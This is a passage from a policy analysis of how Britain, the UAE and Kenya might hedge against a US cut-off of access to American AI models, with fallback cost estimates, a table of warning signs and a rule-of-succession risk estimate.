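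If staff need three days to get the fallback running, it saves €420 million instead of €504 million in an 18-day cut-off, and the break-even chance rises to about 24%. The same delay hardly affects the 180-day case, so practising the switch helps most in short interruptions.

A real government should also be careful about how it arrives at its 30% estimate. There is no known case of Washington cutting a partner off from all American models, even in June 2026, so the record supports a lower chance of a complete cutoff, with much more uncertainty.

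### Three countries, three mixes

Britain depends heavily on American models, but through its AI Security Institute it can test an open-weight fallback for the health service better than almost any other government could. It also has some capacity to build its own models. On 8 June 2026, four days before the suspension, the British company Cosine announced a model called Lumen Sovereign with backing from BT, HSBC, the defence company BAE and others. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cosine will train it on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. A model of that kind could be a useful reserve for banks and defence firms, provided ministers do not mistake it for a rival to Anthropic's models.

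Britain can keep using hosted American models for most work. When American companies want to build data centres in Britain, it should ask for guaranteed access in return, though Leicht notes that OpenAI has stepped back from its British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should also help other middle powers cooperate. It could start by sharing its test results, which would take few resources.

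The UAE's deals with Washington permit large shipments of chips, but Leicht says it was in no position to ask for guaranteed access to frontier models. As American companies come to rely on the Abu Dhabi campus, it can ask for that access. It is already hedging with open-weight models in a way that is unlikely to offend Washington. In July the Emirati company G42 joined an alliance on open models that Nvidia had started, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, and G42's chief executive called frontier open models "essential". Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister, described the aim to Axios as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The UAE's most urgent problem may be physical security. After the Iranian strikes, it should let banks and hospitals keep encrypted copies of their systems abroad, even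 if that means giving up some local control.

Kenya has little leverage, but refusing American models would be a poor response, because the country would give up their benefits now to avoid losing access that it may never lose. It can instead make sure its power grid and the port of Mombasa can run without the models, using written manual procedures and staff who have practised them. One or two open-weight models on a few servers could handle translation, tax and much clinical paperwork. Contracts should require that Kenya can move its data and software to another supplier. Kenya could also share servers and testing with its neighbours. If the coalition that Brookings proposes ever forms, members would earn access by contributing energy as well as money, and Kenya could contribute geothermal power.

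### Signs that would change the choice

A government should write down in advance what would make it rely more or less on the United States, because after a shock officials tend to find reasons for whatever they already wanted to do.

| Sign | What should change |
|---|---|
| Washington publishes criteria for restricted models and lets foreigners appeal | More critical work can move to hosted models |
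| Washington threatens AI access in a trade or tax dispute | Less critical work should depend on them, even if the threat is withdrawn |
| A cut-off removes a model that foreigners have used for a year or more | Estimates of the damage should rise, as well as of the chance |
| Open-weight models fall more than a year behind | Money should move from the fallback to access deals and leverage |
| Chinese companies stop publishing their best models | Staff should save the current ones and test American and European replacements |

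These signs are meant to keep a country from reacting to the last headline. Laplace's rule of succession shows how little one event or one quiet year should change an estimate of the risk. To estimate the chance of an event next year, the rule adds one to the number of years in which it has happened, then divides by the number of years observed plus two. If the invented country's analysts count the June suspension as the one cut-off in the four years since ChatGPT's launch, the rule gives 2/6, or 33%. A second cut-off next year would raise the estimate to 3/7, or 43%, and a year without one would lower it to 2/7, or 29%.

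All three figures are above the 20% at which the fallback becomes worthwhile, so the decision stays the same. It would take five quiet years in a row to bring the estimate below that. The rule assumes that every year is alike. A new administration or a binding agreement would make that untrue and be a good reason to start the estimate again, but a warm summit or an angry speech would not.
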